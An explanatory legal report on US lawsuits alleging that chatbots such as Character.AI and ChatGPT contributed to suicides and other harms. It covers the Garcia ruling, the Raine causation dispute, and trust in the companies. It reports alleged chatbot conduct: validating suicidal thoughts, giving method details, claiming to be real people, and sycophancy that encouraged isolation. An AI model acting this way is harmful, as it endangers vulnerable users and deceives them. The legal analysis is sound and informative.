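# Lawsuits over harm from chatbots and what they mean for trust in the companies

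## What plaintiffs must prove and what trust in a company means

Since October 2024, families, injured users and state governments have sued in American courts, claiming that conversations with AI chatbots led to suicides, delusions, killings and fatal drug use. The main defendants are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Character Technologies, whose app Character.AI lets people talk with fictional characters; and Google, which makes Gemini. Several families have sued Google and Character Technologies together. These are civil cases, so a plaintiff who wins gets money or an order that the company change something.

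Megan Garcia brought the earliest of the well-known cases after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. TruLaw, a website that recruits injury claimants, dates her suit against Character Technologies to October 2024. Three more complaints against that company and Google followed within two days in September 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI, Google Sued Again Over Chatbot Harm to Children* (2025). By then the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine had sued OpenAI over his death. On November 6, 2025, two legal groups filed seven more suits against OpenAI, for six adults and a teenager. Four of the seven had died by suicide, Fortune (2025) reported. The survivors described delusions followed by involuntary commitment, damaged professional reputations and debt, according to Tech Justice Law Project's *Seven “AI Delusional Disorder” Cases* (2025).

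Later suits alleged a wider range of harm. In December 2025, the estate of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old woman whose son killed her and then himself, sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT had intensified the son's paranoid delusions (Fortune, 2025). Victims of a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and their families sued OpenAI in April and September 2026. The parents of a 19-year-old student who died of an accidental overdose sued in May over alleged drug advice (Daily Journal, *Parents sue OpenAI, claim ChatGPT encouraged drug use*, 2026). In June, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, and eight more states followed on October 14 (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). Lawyers for a 13-year-old girl announced a suit over Google's own chatbot, Gemini, on November 4, and the aggregator AI Directory describes an earlier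 Gemini suit by the family of Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old who died in October 2025.

Nobody keeps an official tally of these lawsuits. Dupré's *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits* (2026) gave that figure on September 4. By October 15, an unofficial count in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns* (2026) stood at around 80, including state suits. That count is rough, because the blog's list of state suits against OpenAI includes a Pennsylvania complaint that appears to be against Character.AI. It also overstates the number of separate events, since one event can lead to many claims. Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* counts 37 from that shooting alone. In San Francisco, a single judge is handling many of the ChatGPT cases together in a "coordinated proceeding", as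 California calls it. It began with twelve cases in February 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) put the total at 33 by December 1.

### Wrongful death, survival and negligence

A death usually leads to two claims, which belong to different people. Zane Shamblin's case, one of the seven from November 2025, includes both. He died by suicide at 23 after a conversation with ChatGPT that, his parents allege, lasted four hours and romanticized suicide. In the wrongful-death claim, his parents sue for their own loss, which in California covers his companionship and any support he would have given them, but not their grief. In the survival claim, his estate sues for what he could have claimed had he lived.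 People who survive their injuries sue in their own names.

Both claims depend on an underlying wrong, and plaintiffs in the chatbot cases mostly plead negligence and a defective product. To prove negligence, a plaintiff must show that each of four elements is more likely than not: the defendant owed a duty of care, it breached that duty by taking less care than a reasonable company would have, the breach caused the injury, and there was damage, meaning a loss that the law compensates. "Damages", in the plural, are the money awarded for that loss.

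Defendants can contest each element. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs have to establish that OpenAI owed a duty to people who never used its product. To show breach, Shamblin's parents allege that OpenAI was accumulating data about their son's suicidal thoughts while ChatGPT kept validating them, according to the law firm McGuireWoods' reading of the complaint in *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025). To prove causation, plaintiffs must show both that a chatbot can cause this kind of harm and that it did so in their case. The second is especially hard to prove in suicide cases, because suicide rarely has a single cause.

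### When a design is defective

Under strict product liability, a seller is liable for an injury that a defective product causes, even if everyone who worked on the product took reasonable care. With a manufacturing defect, such as one exploding soda bottle in ten thousand, a court can compare the defective unit with the good ones. A design defect is in every unit, so there are no good ones to compare it with. California courts instead use a test from the state Supreme Court's decision in *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co.* (1978).

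In 1970, Ray Barker was operating a high-lift loader, which is similar to a large forklift, on sloping ground at a building site. The load seemed to tip, his coworkers shouted at him to jump, and falling lumber hit him as he scrambled away. The loader had no seat belt, roll bar or outriggers (side arms that steady a machine). In his lawsuit, the court ruled that a jury could find a product defective under either of two tests.

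Under the consumer-expectations test, the plaintiff must show that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used in a way the maker intended or could reasonably foresee. Under the risk-benefit test, the plaintiff must show that the design caused the injury, and the maker must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its dangers. The jury may consider how grave and how likely the danger was, whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost, and what disadvantages it would have had for the product and its users. That last factor mattered in Barker's case because the defense experts testified that a seat belt would have made the loader more dangerous by slowing the operator's escape.

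The court put the burden on the maker because the maker has most of the facts about alternative designs and their cost. It also allowed juries to judge the design with hindsight. The court described this shift in the law with a borrowed phrase, "from fault to defect". A company that took reasonable precautions may therefore defeat a negligence claim and still lose on strict liability.

Suppose a chatbot is designed to keep replying for as long as the user keeps typing, whatever the subject. A user who has been talking to it about suicide for hours makes an attempt, survives, and sues over the design.

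On the first test, the user's lawyers would argue that people assume a chat program is safe to talk to, and that no ordinary person expects it to carry on as before with someone in that state. The company would reply that people expect a chatbot to answer, as this one did, and have no settled idea of how software should handle a crisis. That reply could keep the jury from applying the first test at all. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), a case about a car wheel that broke loose in a collision and crushed the driver's ankles, the Supreme Court of California reserved the consumer-expectations test for products whose safety people can judge from everyday experience. People have had everyday experience of chatbots for only a few years, so it is hard to say which way a court would go.

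The second test needs an alternative design for comparison, such as a detector that stops the conversation and shows a crisis line. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in a thousand long conversations involves a user in danger, and that the detector stops nine in ten of these and wrongly stops one in a hundred of the others. In 100,000 long conversations, it would stop 90 of the 100 that involve a user in danger and 999 that don't, or about eleven mistakes for every correct stop. The company would point to the novelist cut off in mid-chapter and, more seriously, to the lonely user for whom an abrupt ending would itself be painful. The plaintiff would point to the 90 correct stops and add that the program could hand the conversation to a person instead of closing it. Since most of the mistakes do little harm and a missed case could end in a death, a jury might well find the endless design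 defective. But the company's burden begins only after the plaintiff has shown that the endless conversation, and not just the user's existing despair, helped cause the attempt.

A rule for ending conversations is easier to challenge than a chatbot's individual sentences, because someone decides whether to have the rule but nobody writes the sentences. National Law Review suggests that the usual search for a feasible alternative design may fit such systems badly. The law firm review K&L Gates' *AI Product Liability* (2026) finds that plaintiffs now aim their complaints at guardrails, default settings and the handling of emergencies, partly to avoid arguments about whether a chatbot's words are protected speech. Free speech is one of three defenses that could end a design claim before a jury weighs risks and benefits. The others are that a chatbot is a service and not a product, which OpenAI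 argues about ChatGPT, and that the claim is barred by Section 230, the US law that protects online services from liability for content that others supply.

### Warnings and punitive damages

A product can also be defective because it lacks an adequate warning. In a failure-to-warn claim, the plaintiff must show that the maker knew or should have known of a risk and didn't adequately warn of it, and that a warning would have made a difference. Shamblin's parents allege that OpenAI could have known about psychological dependency when it released GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and that a proper warning would have made their son more skeptical and led him to seek help from people.

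A warning does not excuse a bad design, though. The *Barker* court cited its earlier holding that a jury could find a power mower with an unguarded hole defective, even though any buyer could see the hole. So even if the maker of the endless chatbot warned users about long conversations at the start of every session, it could still have to defend its decision never to end one.

Plaintiffs can also seek punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant and deter others, but these are harder to get than compensation. In California the plaintiff must prove malice, oppression or fraud by clear and convincing evidence. If the defendant is a company, the plaintiff must also trace that conduct to an officer, director or managing agent. Conscious disregard of other people's safety can count as malice. Punitive damages are available on the survival claim but, with a narrow exception, not on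 the wrongful-death claim, which gives families a reason to bring both.

That rule helps explain why so many complaints dwell on what executives knew. The plaintiffs of November 2025 allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic", meaning it flattered and agreed with users to a harmful degree. In the Gemini case of November 2026, the girl's lawyers allege in their own summary, EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026), that Google's executives knew their new model was the most dangerous yet and hurried it out to gain on competitors. Proving such claims depends largely on the companies' internal records, which plaintiffs can't see at the start of a case.

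### From complaint to appeal

A case opens with the complaint, which gives the plaintiff's untested account of the facts and the legal claims based on it. Complaints in chatbot cases often quote long stretches of conversation, which makes them look like proof, but the plaintiff's lawyers chose which passages to include.

A defendant usually responds first with a motion to dismiss, which California's state courts call a demurrer. Weichel (2026) reported on September 18, in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, that OpenAI had filed dozens of these in the Tumbler Ridge cases. At this stage the judge hears no witnesses, assumes the alleged facts are true, and decides only whether the law would offer a remedy on those facts.

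News reports constantly blur the difference between allowing a claim to proceed and finding it true. On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss much of Garcia's suit against Character Technologies and Google because Garcia had adequately pleaded a number of claims. Rinkerman (2026), in *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts*, lists those claims, including one that Google "aided and abetted" the other company's alleged wrongdoing. Quoted outside the list, that entry would look like a finding against Google, but Rinkerman explains in a footnote that such rulings do not determine that the alleged facts are true or that the claims will succeed. Similarly, a judge who dismisses a case has decided that the company would not be liable even if everything in the complaint had happened, without deciding whether it did.

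If the case is not dismissed, it moves to discovery, in which the two sides demand each other's documents and question witnesses under oath. K&L Gates expects the important evidence in AI cases to be test results, monitoring signals and the history of changes to a product. Either side may then ask for summary judgment, in which a judge decides the case without a trial because the evidence leaves no real factual dispute. In a coordinated proceeding, one judge manages this work for all the cases and may pick a few for early bellwether trials, whose results help both sides estimate what the rest are worth.

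Most civil cases end in a settlement. In *Montoya*, a Colorado family's suit against Character Technologies, the parties told the court on January 6, 2026 that they had agreed in principle to settle, and asked it to pause the case while they finished the agreement. A settlement usually contains no admission of liability, and no judge or jury rules on the facts.

A trial does produce a verdict, but an appeal court may overturn it. The jury in Barker's case found for the manufacturer by ten votes to two. The state supreme court reversed the judgment in January 1978, more than seven years after the accident. The trial judge had applied the wrong standard by telling the jurors to ask whether the loader was "unreasonably dangerous for its intended use". Appeal courts look for legal errors and do not hear the witnesses again. The reversal gave Barker the right to a new trial but did not decide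 whether the loader was defective.

### Trust and trustworthiness

Whether these companies are liable is a separate question from whether people rely on them and whether they should. The philosopher Onora O'Neill, who gave the BBC's Reith Lectures on trust in 2002, has long objected to treating trust and trustworthiness as the same thing. Trust is a user's willingness to rely on a company or its product, and a company is trustworthy if it merits that reliance. On O'Neill's view, it makes little sense to want more trust in general, because trusting someone who doesn't deserve it is bad for the person who trusts. People need to judge well when to trust and when not to, and for that they need evidence about whether the other party is competent, honest and reliable in the matter at hand.

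The most widely used model of trust in organizations comes from *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (1995), by the management scholars Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman. It defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, whether or not one can monitor or control that party, and names three qualities that lead people to trust. Ability is skill in a particular domain. Benevolence is wanting to do the truster good, apart from any profit in it. Integrity is holding to principles, including honesty, that the truster finds acceptable. In this model all three are the truster's perceptions, and O'Neill asks whether those perceptions are right.

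People who trust a chatbot in one domain may not have good reason to trust it in another. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died by suicide in April 2026, had started using ChatGPT in 2023 for schoolwork, photo captions and questions about faith. "We felt that our son is totally safe," his father told reporters, according to Focal News. The father's suit alleges that the chatbot later took on the role of a philosophy mentor and romanticized death. His lawyers expected the suit to join the coordinated cases, in which OpenAI argues, among other things, that ChatGPT is a service outside product liability law. However the court rules, ChatGPT's skill with homework was poor evidence of how it would respond to a boy in crisis, and nothing in its single text box shows users when they have moved from one domain to the other.

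The legal claims bear on ability, integrity and benevolence to different degrees. A design-defect claim relates most closely to ability, since the jury examines what the product does. Failure to warn and fraud concern integrity. Allegations that a company built a chatbot to hold users' attention at the expense of their safety concern benevolence, and they matter most to claims for negligence and punitive damages, where the company's conduct is at issue. *Barker* also separates trust from trustworthiness in a way that O'Neill might recognize. Its first test depends on what ordinary people expect of a product, which is close to what they trust it to do. The court added a second test that doesn't depend on those expectations, partly so that a maker could not escape responsibility because the public already thought poorly of its product.

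## Garcia v. Character Technologies and the free-speech defence

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer III. The company argued that even if her account was true, the First Amendment protected the chatbot conversations, as it protects novels and songs. Judge Anne Conway addressed that argument on May 21, 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), apparently the first ruling on it in a chatbot case.

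### What Garcia alleged

Conway's order takes its facts from Garcia's complaint. Sewell downloaded Character.AI in April 2023 and talked mostly with characters from *Game of Thrones*, especially one playing Daenerys Targaryen, but also with one presented as a licensed therapist. Garcia alleged that he was addicted within a couple of months. He wrote in a journal that he could not go a day without the Daenerys character. He spent more time alone in his room, quit the basketball team and saw a therapist, who didn't know about the app and blamed social media. In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. Five days later he found it and asked the Daenerys character what it would say if he could "come home" to it right away. It replied "please do my sweet king", and he died by suicide shortly afterwards.

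Garcia objected to how the app worked as well as to what the characters said. They stuttered, said "Uhm" and displayed the dots that show someone is typing, and many insisted, when asked, that they were real people. Until August 2024, the app was rated for ages 12 and up. It did not check ages, and users could not report problems or filter out indecent content. Garcia also alleged that the defendants used Sewell's data to hold his attention and so collect more data for their models. In Senate testimony in September 2025, Garcia (2025) said the app's memory captured "a psychiatric profile of our kids". In an Associated Press report carried by the Free Speech Center at MTSU, the company said it cared deeply about users' safety and aimed to provide a space that was "engaging and safe".

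Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google, where both founders had worked. Her claims included strict product liability, negligence, wrongful death, deceptive trade practices, intentional infliction of emotional distress, and unjust enrichment, the claim that the defendants had unfairly kept a benefit.

### The argument that the conversations are protected speech

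The First Amendment limits civil suits as well as criminal laws, because a court that makes a publisher pay damages for its words is using state power against speech. In its motion to dismiss, Character Technologies argued that this rule covers speech that allegedly leads to suicide. *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers* (Rinkerman, 2026) reproduces the core of the motion, which compares the case with failed suits over music, films, television and video games. The company's lawyer wrote that "[t]he medium makes no difference," according to Courthouse News.

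The precedent closest to Sewell's death is *McCollum v. CBS* (1988). John McCollum, a troubled 19-year-old, killed himself after listening to Ozzy Osbourne for hours, and his parents blamed songs including "Suicide Solution". A California appeal court upheld the dismissal of their suit. Speech is unprotected incitement only if the speaker intends it to produce imminent harmful action and it is likely to do so, and the court did not believe that anyone would mistake song lyrics for an order to act at once. It also held that the suicide was not a foreseeable result of releasing the record, so the defendants owed McCollum no duty to prevent it.

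Other courts rejected claims over the game *Dungeons & Dragons*, over *Mortal Kombat*, which a mother said had inspired a player to stab her son, and over the films, games and websites that families blamed for a school shooting. Their reasoning is hard to dismiss, because almost any powerful work will reach some reader in a dangerous state of mind, and a writer who was liable for that reader's reaction would have to write for the most fragile person in the audience. In a 1979 case about television that Conway cites, a Florida court said that viewers who are "particularly sensitive or insensitive" should not determine what everyone else may watch.

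Interactivity does not remove the protection either. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the US Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors. It held that games communicate ideas through characters, dialogue and plot, and through the player's interaction with the virtual world. A teenager trading lines with a chatbot that plays Daenerys Targaryen is interacting with a fictional character in much the same way.

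The company added that its users have a right to receive speech, whoever or whatever produces it. This argument didn't require the company to identify a speaker, which would have been awkward because nobody there wrote or read the words. It also applied to everyone else who used the app. The think tank AEI explains that Garcia wanted a court order fundamentally changing how the chatbots worked, so a victory for her would have affected what millions of other people could read.

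### "Not prepared" to call it speech

Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights. She compared the company to a beer seller whom the Supreme Court had allowed to challenge an Oklahoma law on behalf of the young men the seller could not serve. But the users' right would matter only if the chatbot's output was speech, and she wrote that she was "not prepared" to decide that question in the company's favor "at this stage".

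Her main reason was that the defendants had compared chatbots to video games and social media, which receive protection, without explaining how they are alike. She described speech as expressive, meaning that it communicates ideas, even if the message is unclear. She drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's separate opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social media moderation. Barrett had written that an algorithm built to remove posts with a particular view carries out its owner's choice to exclude a message. But if the owner tells an AI tool to remove whatever is "hateful" and a language model determines what that means, it is less clear that any human has made an expressive choice. Conway thought Character.AI's output looked more like the second case.

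The judge did not rule that chatbot output is unprotected. The defendants could have raised the free-speech defence again at summary judgment, with evidence about how the company trained and instructed its characters.

The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group, called the judge's analysis "cursory". The group's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* argues that people use AI to create expression as they use any other tool, and that its output deserves the same protection. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman argues more bluntly that stringing words together is speech, and that the only sensible question is who the speaker was. He also criticizes the defense for relying on listeners' rights, since the listener in this case had allegedly become addicted to what he was receiving. He thinks the companies gave up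 stronger arguments about their own right to publish.

The charge that Conway treated the question cursorily is partly fair. She gave it about five of her 49 pages, and much of that space went to faults in the defendants' briefs. Leaving it open also hurt the defendants, because a free-speech defense is most useful at the start of a case. A company that wins only after years of discovery has already spent heavily defending its speech. But Conway had no evidence yet about how the characters worked, and FIRE's comparison with other tools assumes an answer to Barrett's question. Someone who writes a story with AI and publishes it has plainly chosen to say something. When a character answers a boy, only the developers might have made such a choice, and they did not know what it would say.

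### How far the old cases apply

Garcia argued that a chatbot's predictive text is not speech and that, even if it were, the First Amendment would not protect output this harmful, according to Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends* (2025). *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997) gives her second argument some support. In that case, a hired killer had followed a published manual for contract killers and murdered three people. A federal appeals court allowed the victims' relatives to sue the publisher, holding that the First Amendment does not protect someone who intentionally helps others commit crimes.

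*Rice* would not have helped Garcia much, though. The publisher had conceded, for the purposes of its motion, that it intended to help criminals, and its book consisted of detailed instructions. Garcia did not need to claim that Character Technologies wanted its users to die, and the exchanges Conway quotes from her complaint are romantic and sexual role play. *Rice* fits better where a chatbot allegedly gave practical help with a crime, but the plaintiff would still face the problem of intent.

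In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), the Supreme Court of California held a radio station liable for a motorist's death after its live broadcasts encouraged teenagers to race each other across Los Angeles for a prize. The *McCollum* court saw no such live encouragement in Osbourne's songs, which he had recorded years earlier for nobody in particular. A chatbot replies within seconds to what one person has just typed, so *McCollum* is a weaker precedent for chatbot companies than the similarity of the deaths suggests. The companies can still answer that the radio station's staff knew what they were urging listeners to do, whereas no employee was following Sewell's conversation.

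### Design defects and ideas

Conway also had to decide whether Character.AI was a product, because Florida's strict liability applies only to products. Courts generally do not treat ideas, words or images as products, which is another reason the suits over games and films failed. But they sometimes separate the ideas from the thing that delivers them. Conway relied on a Florida case in which a Lyft driver had hit someone, allegedly because Lyft's app distracted him. That court treated the app as a product because the claim concerned its design, not any idea it expressed.

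The judge ruled that Character.AI was a product only "so far as" Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app and not from ideas or expressions within it. The claims about missing age checks, missing reporting tools and the characters' human mannerisms concerned the app's design. She reasoned that what the characters said might ultimately have harmed Sewell, but that those conversations were possible only because of the alleged defects.

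That last step is the most vulnerable part of the ruling. The Lyft app would have been just as distracting if it had displayed nonsense, but Character.AI could hurt Sewell only through what its words meant to him. An age check would have helped him only because the conversations it blocked were unsuitable for a 14-year-old. By the same logic, a record shop that didn't check ages would be selling a defective product. Goldman calls the line between design and content "illusory" for this reason and adds that designing an app is a form of expression.

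Still, the distinction is somewhat useful if one asks whether a company could fix the alleged defect without changing any dialogue. It could add an age check, a reporting button or a limit on session length, or remove the typing dots. It could not stop characters from stuttering or claiming to be human without changing what they say, so those complaints are closer to content than Conway acknowledged. Goldman also objected that the First Amendment prevented the government from requiring age checks online. The Supreme Court weakened that objection in June 2025, when it upheld a Texas law requiring age verification on pornographic websites.

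Most of the other claims survived too. Conway found that the defendants owed a duty of care because releasing the app had created a foreseeable risk that they were in a position to control. The failure-to-warn claim survived because Garcia said she would have kept Sewell off the app had she known the dangers. The deceptive-practices claim bears most directly on the company's honesty. Conway let it proceed because Garcia had alleged that characters claimed to be real people and that Sewell believed Daenerys was real. Garcia had not alleged that he believed the "therapist" held a license.

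Conway dismissed only the claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress. Florida law typically requires outrageous conduct involving offensive physical contact, and the conduct here took place entirely on a screen. It was also directed at Sewell, not at his mother, who was not present.

### Google's part

Google argued that it had neither made nor distributed Character.AI and was only an investor and service supplier. Garcia described a larger role. At Google, Shazeer and De Freitas had developed LaMDA, an earlier conversational model, which the company refused to release in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies. They left that November to start Character Technologies. In 2023 Google began supplying the startup with computing power in return for a note convertible into shares, and in August 2024 the two companies announced a $2.7 billion deal under which Google licensed the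 startup's technology and rehired both founders.

Conway allowed two theories of liability. One treats Google as the maker of a component of the app. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's development, and that there would have been no product without Google's chips. Conway wrote that it would not have been enough for Character Technologies to have used technology similar to what Google had made public.

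The other theory is that Google aided and abetted the startup's wrongdoing, which requires actual knowledge and substantial help. Google denied both. On knowledge, Conway pointed to the allegation that Google's own researchers had studied the dangers of its models and warned that users might "ascribe too much meaning" to their text. On help, she contrasted Google's cloud services, which it had allegedly tailored to one customer, with the services in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), where the Supreme Court refused to hold Twitter liable for assisting the terrorist group ISIS, which had used the platform on the same terms as everyone else.

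Goldman worries that the component theory could make any developer strictly liable for what other companies build on its model, and that developers would then refuse to share their models. The worry is reasonable because the theory does apply to ordinary suppliers of defective parts, but few suppliers have a history with a customer like the one Garcia described. The knowledge finding was also fragile because it rested on research into an earlier model. Goldman notes that Google might later have shown that it or the startup had dealt with the problem.

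### Section 230 and text that a model writes

Conway's order does not discuss Section 230, the defence that social media companies usually raise first. A commentator told Fortune in October 2025 that Character.AI had not raised it in this case and took that as a sign that the company doubted the defence would work.

The wording of the law supports that doubt. A service cannot be treated as the publisher of information from "another" content provider, defined as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. A company whose own model composes a reply seems to be at least partly responsible for it. Reason reports that Chris Cox, who co-wrote the law as a congressman, said in 2023 that it "will not be a defense" when ChatGPT creates unlawful content. The magazine also considers the opposite view, that a chatbot might count as a separate speaker because its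 developer can't predict each answer. The law professor Eugene Volokh has pointed out that immunity for a chatbot's libels would leave the victim with nobody to sue.

A company would have a better argument if its model merely repeated what someone else supplied. Character.AI lets users create characters by entering a name and a description, so it could have tried to attribute some of the output to users. Garcia anticipated this by alleging that such characters rely mainly on the company's programming and training data.

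A federal judge in California considered a similar question in March 2026, in two cases about fraudulent investment ads on Facebook. In *Bouck v. Meta*, he refused to dismiss the suit under Section 230 because Meta's AI tools had allegedly written some of the false text. Scammers had supplied the idea, but the language was "still the creation of Meta". The same day, in *Suddeth v. Meta*, he held that Section 230 did protect Meta when the plaintiffs complained only that its algorithms spread the scammers' ads. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (Goldman, 2026) suggests reading *Bouck* to mean that Section 230 does not protect newly generated text. In June the judge dismissed *Bouck* anyway, because federal securities law barred the claims.

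By early December 2026, no court appears to have decided whether Section 230 protects the maker of a chatbot accused of injuring someone, but plaintiffs are already preparing for that defense. Vandana Joshi, whose husband died in a 2025 shooting at Florida State University that ChatGPT allegedly helped to plan, argued against it in her original complaint, before OpenAI could raise it. In *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits*, Miller (2026) expects the law to be tested too in a suit against Elon Musk's company xAI, whose chatbot allegedly made sexual images from photographs of teenagers.

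A company that raises the defence and loses may have to wait a long time before an appeals court reviews the ruling. In August 2026, the federal appeals court that covers California dismissed Meta's immediate appeal of a trial judge's decision to deny it Section 230 protection, in an opinion by Nguyen (2026) in *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc*.

### The settlement and what the order is worth elsewhere

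Character Technologies also tried to appeal early. A federal trial judge may permit this when a debatable question of law could significantly shorten the case. In its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), FIRE urged Conway to allow the appeal. Two digital-rights groups, the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, did the same in their *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025). Conway declined to accept outside briefs and refused permission to appeal on July 15, 2025. According to MLex's *Character.AI, Google denied immediate appeal in US teen suicide case* (2025), she reasoned that the case would go forward even if the companies won the appeal, and that the higher court would have to examine Garcia's factual allegations as well as the law.

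The case settled before the higher court could rule. On January 7, 2026, about six weeks after Character.AI had ended open-ended chat for minors, a court filing quoted by Dawn announced a "mediated settlement in principle" of all claims. The settlement covered the company, both founders and Google, and the defendants also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, CNN's Duffy reported. The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the agreement or reopen the suit for good cause, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). In late July, Rinkerman still described the case as settled on largely undisclosed terms, so nobody outside the negotiations can tell how much the families were to receive or how the defendants divided the cost. Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in October.

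Garcia's lawyers called the May 2025 order "truly historic". In Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025), they wrote that Conway had reached the core issue of whether the language model behind the app is a defective product. The order only allowed Garcia to try to prove that it is, and the settlement meant she no longer had to.

The order came from a trial judge, so it does not bind other judges, even in the same court. They may find it persuasive or ignore it. Courts must follow the courts above them, so a ruling by the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama would have bound every federal trial judge in those states. Whether an app is a product is also a question of state law. Conway applied Florida law, and California's courts must apply their own.

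The order settled little for Joshi's suit, because the judge in that case is free to disagree with Conway about the First Amendment. Joshi filed in another federal trial court in Florida, which applies the same state law and is under the same appeals court. OpenAI asked the judge in September 2026 to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. By October the two sides were also disputing whether the First Amendment protects OpenAI, Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports.

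## Raine v. OpenAI and the proof of causation

Garcia's case ended before anyone had to prove that a chatbot had caused a death. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, causation is the main dispute. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on August 26, 2025, four and a half months after their son Adam died by suicide at 16. Their *Complaint* (2025) makes seven claims: design defect and failure to warn, each under strict liability and negligence, plus unfair competition, wrongful death and a survival claim.

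### The design choices

The family's fullest account is in the *First Amended Complaint*, which their law firm, Edelson PC, filed in October 2025. Adam began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, for geometry, chemistry and Spanish grammar. By late autumn he was writing to it about anxiety and numbness, and then about suicide. By March he was spending nearly four hours a day on it. The family alleges that ChatGPT gave him technical information about methods, offered to help him write a note, and on his last night answered questions about his preparations.

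The Raines blame several features of GPT-4o. Its memory, which was on by default, stored personal details and used them in later replies. The model wrote as if it felt empathy, agreed with almost everything, and tended to end its replies with an invitation to continue. When Adam said he was close only to ChatGPT and his brother, it replied that his brother had "only met the version of you you let him see". The Los Angeles Times (2025) reported that, on the day of the suit, OpenAI said its goal was to be helpful and not to hold people's attention.

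The family proposes a hard stop as a safer design. They point out that ChatGPT already refused requests for song lyrics and whole books but never ended a conversation with Adam, although OpenAI's software allegedly flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. This is good evidence that a stop was feasible, which matters under *Barker*'s risk-benefit test, but weaker evidence that it would have worked reliably. A request for a book's text is easy to recognize, but by the family's own account, the same software gave a self-harm score of 0% to Adam's last photograph, which showed his preparations. A stop triggered by the 23 high-confidence flags could still have intervened earlier.

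The family also alleges that OpenAI loosened its rules twice. Guidelines from 2022 required ChatGPT to decline requests for self-harm content with a phrase such as "I can't answer that". On May 8, 2024, five days before GPT-4o came out, OpenAI replaced them with the Model Spec, a public rulebook for its models. Under its mental health rules, the assistant was supposed to encourage users to seek support and give them crisis resources, but it "should not change or quit the conversation". On February 12, 2025, two months before Adam's death, OpenAI moved self-harm from its list of disallowed content to a section about taking "extra care in risky situations". The family says Adam went from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 by April.

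This history supports the family's case less clearly than their lawyers suggest. The 2022 guidelines, as the lawyers reproduce them, covered content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm. The lawyers read that as a ban on any discussion of suicide, but a boy who writes that life feels meaningless is not asking for such content. Under the February 2025 rules, the model also "must not encourage or enable self-harm", so the replies the family quotes would have broken the rules in force at the time. That makes the rule change a less certain cause, though it hardly helps OpenAI on strict liability, since a maker's intentions don't make a dangerous product safer. The growth in Adam's use is also ambiguous, because deepening depression alone may lead someone to write more.

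OpenAI offered another possible explanation in a post published on the day the Raines sued. It said that its safeguards were more reliable in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might point a user to a hotline at first but give an answer that broke the rules many messages later. The family also cites two test scores for GPT-4o from OpenAI's documentation for a later model, GPT-5. When testers sought self-harm instructions with single prompts, GPT-4o handled every one correctly, but in conversations with several turns it succeeded 73.5% of the time. The lower score depends on how hard the test conversations were, so it does not measure how often the model failed with real users. But if OpenAI relied on single prompts before release, it did not test the model the way Adam came to use it.

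The failure-to-warn claims depend partly on when OpenAI learned of the weakness. In its post, OpenAI said only that it had learned of it "over time". The family's lawyers treat this as an admission. But they also call the focus on long conversations a distraction from the missing refusal rule, because some of Adam's chats allegedly contained no warning even in the first exchange.

### OpenAI's answer

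OpenAI filed its answer on November 25, 2025. It called the death a tragedy but said that Adam's full chat history showed ChatGPT had not caused it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described having suicidal thoughts years before he used it. According to an NBC News report, carried by 1001rss as *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*, the company also argued that Adam had misused the product, broken its terms and failed to heed warnings, that other people had failed to respond to his distress, and that Section 230 barred the claims. OpenAI also said that GPT-4o had passed thorough mental-health testing before release.

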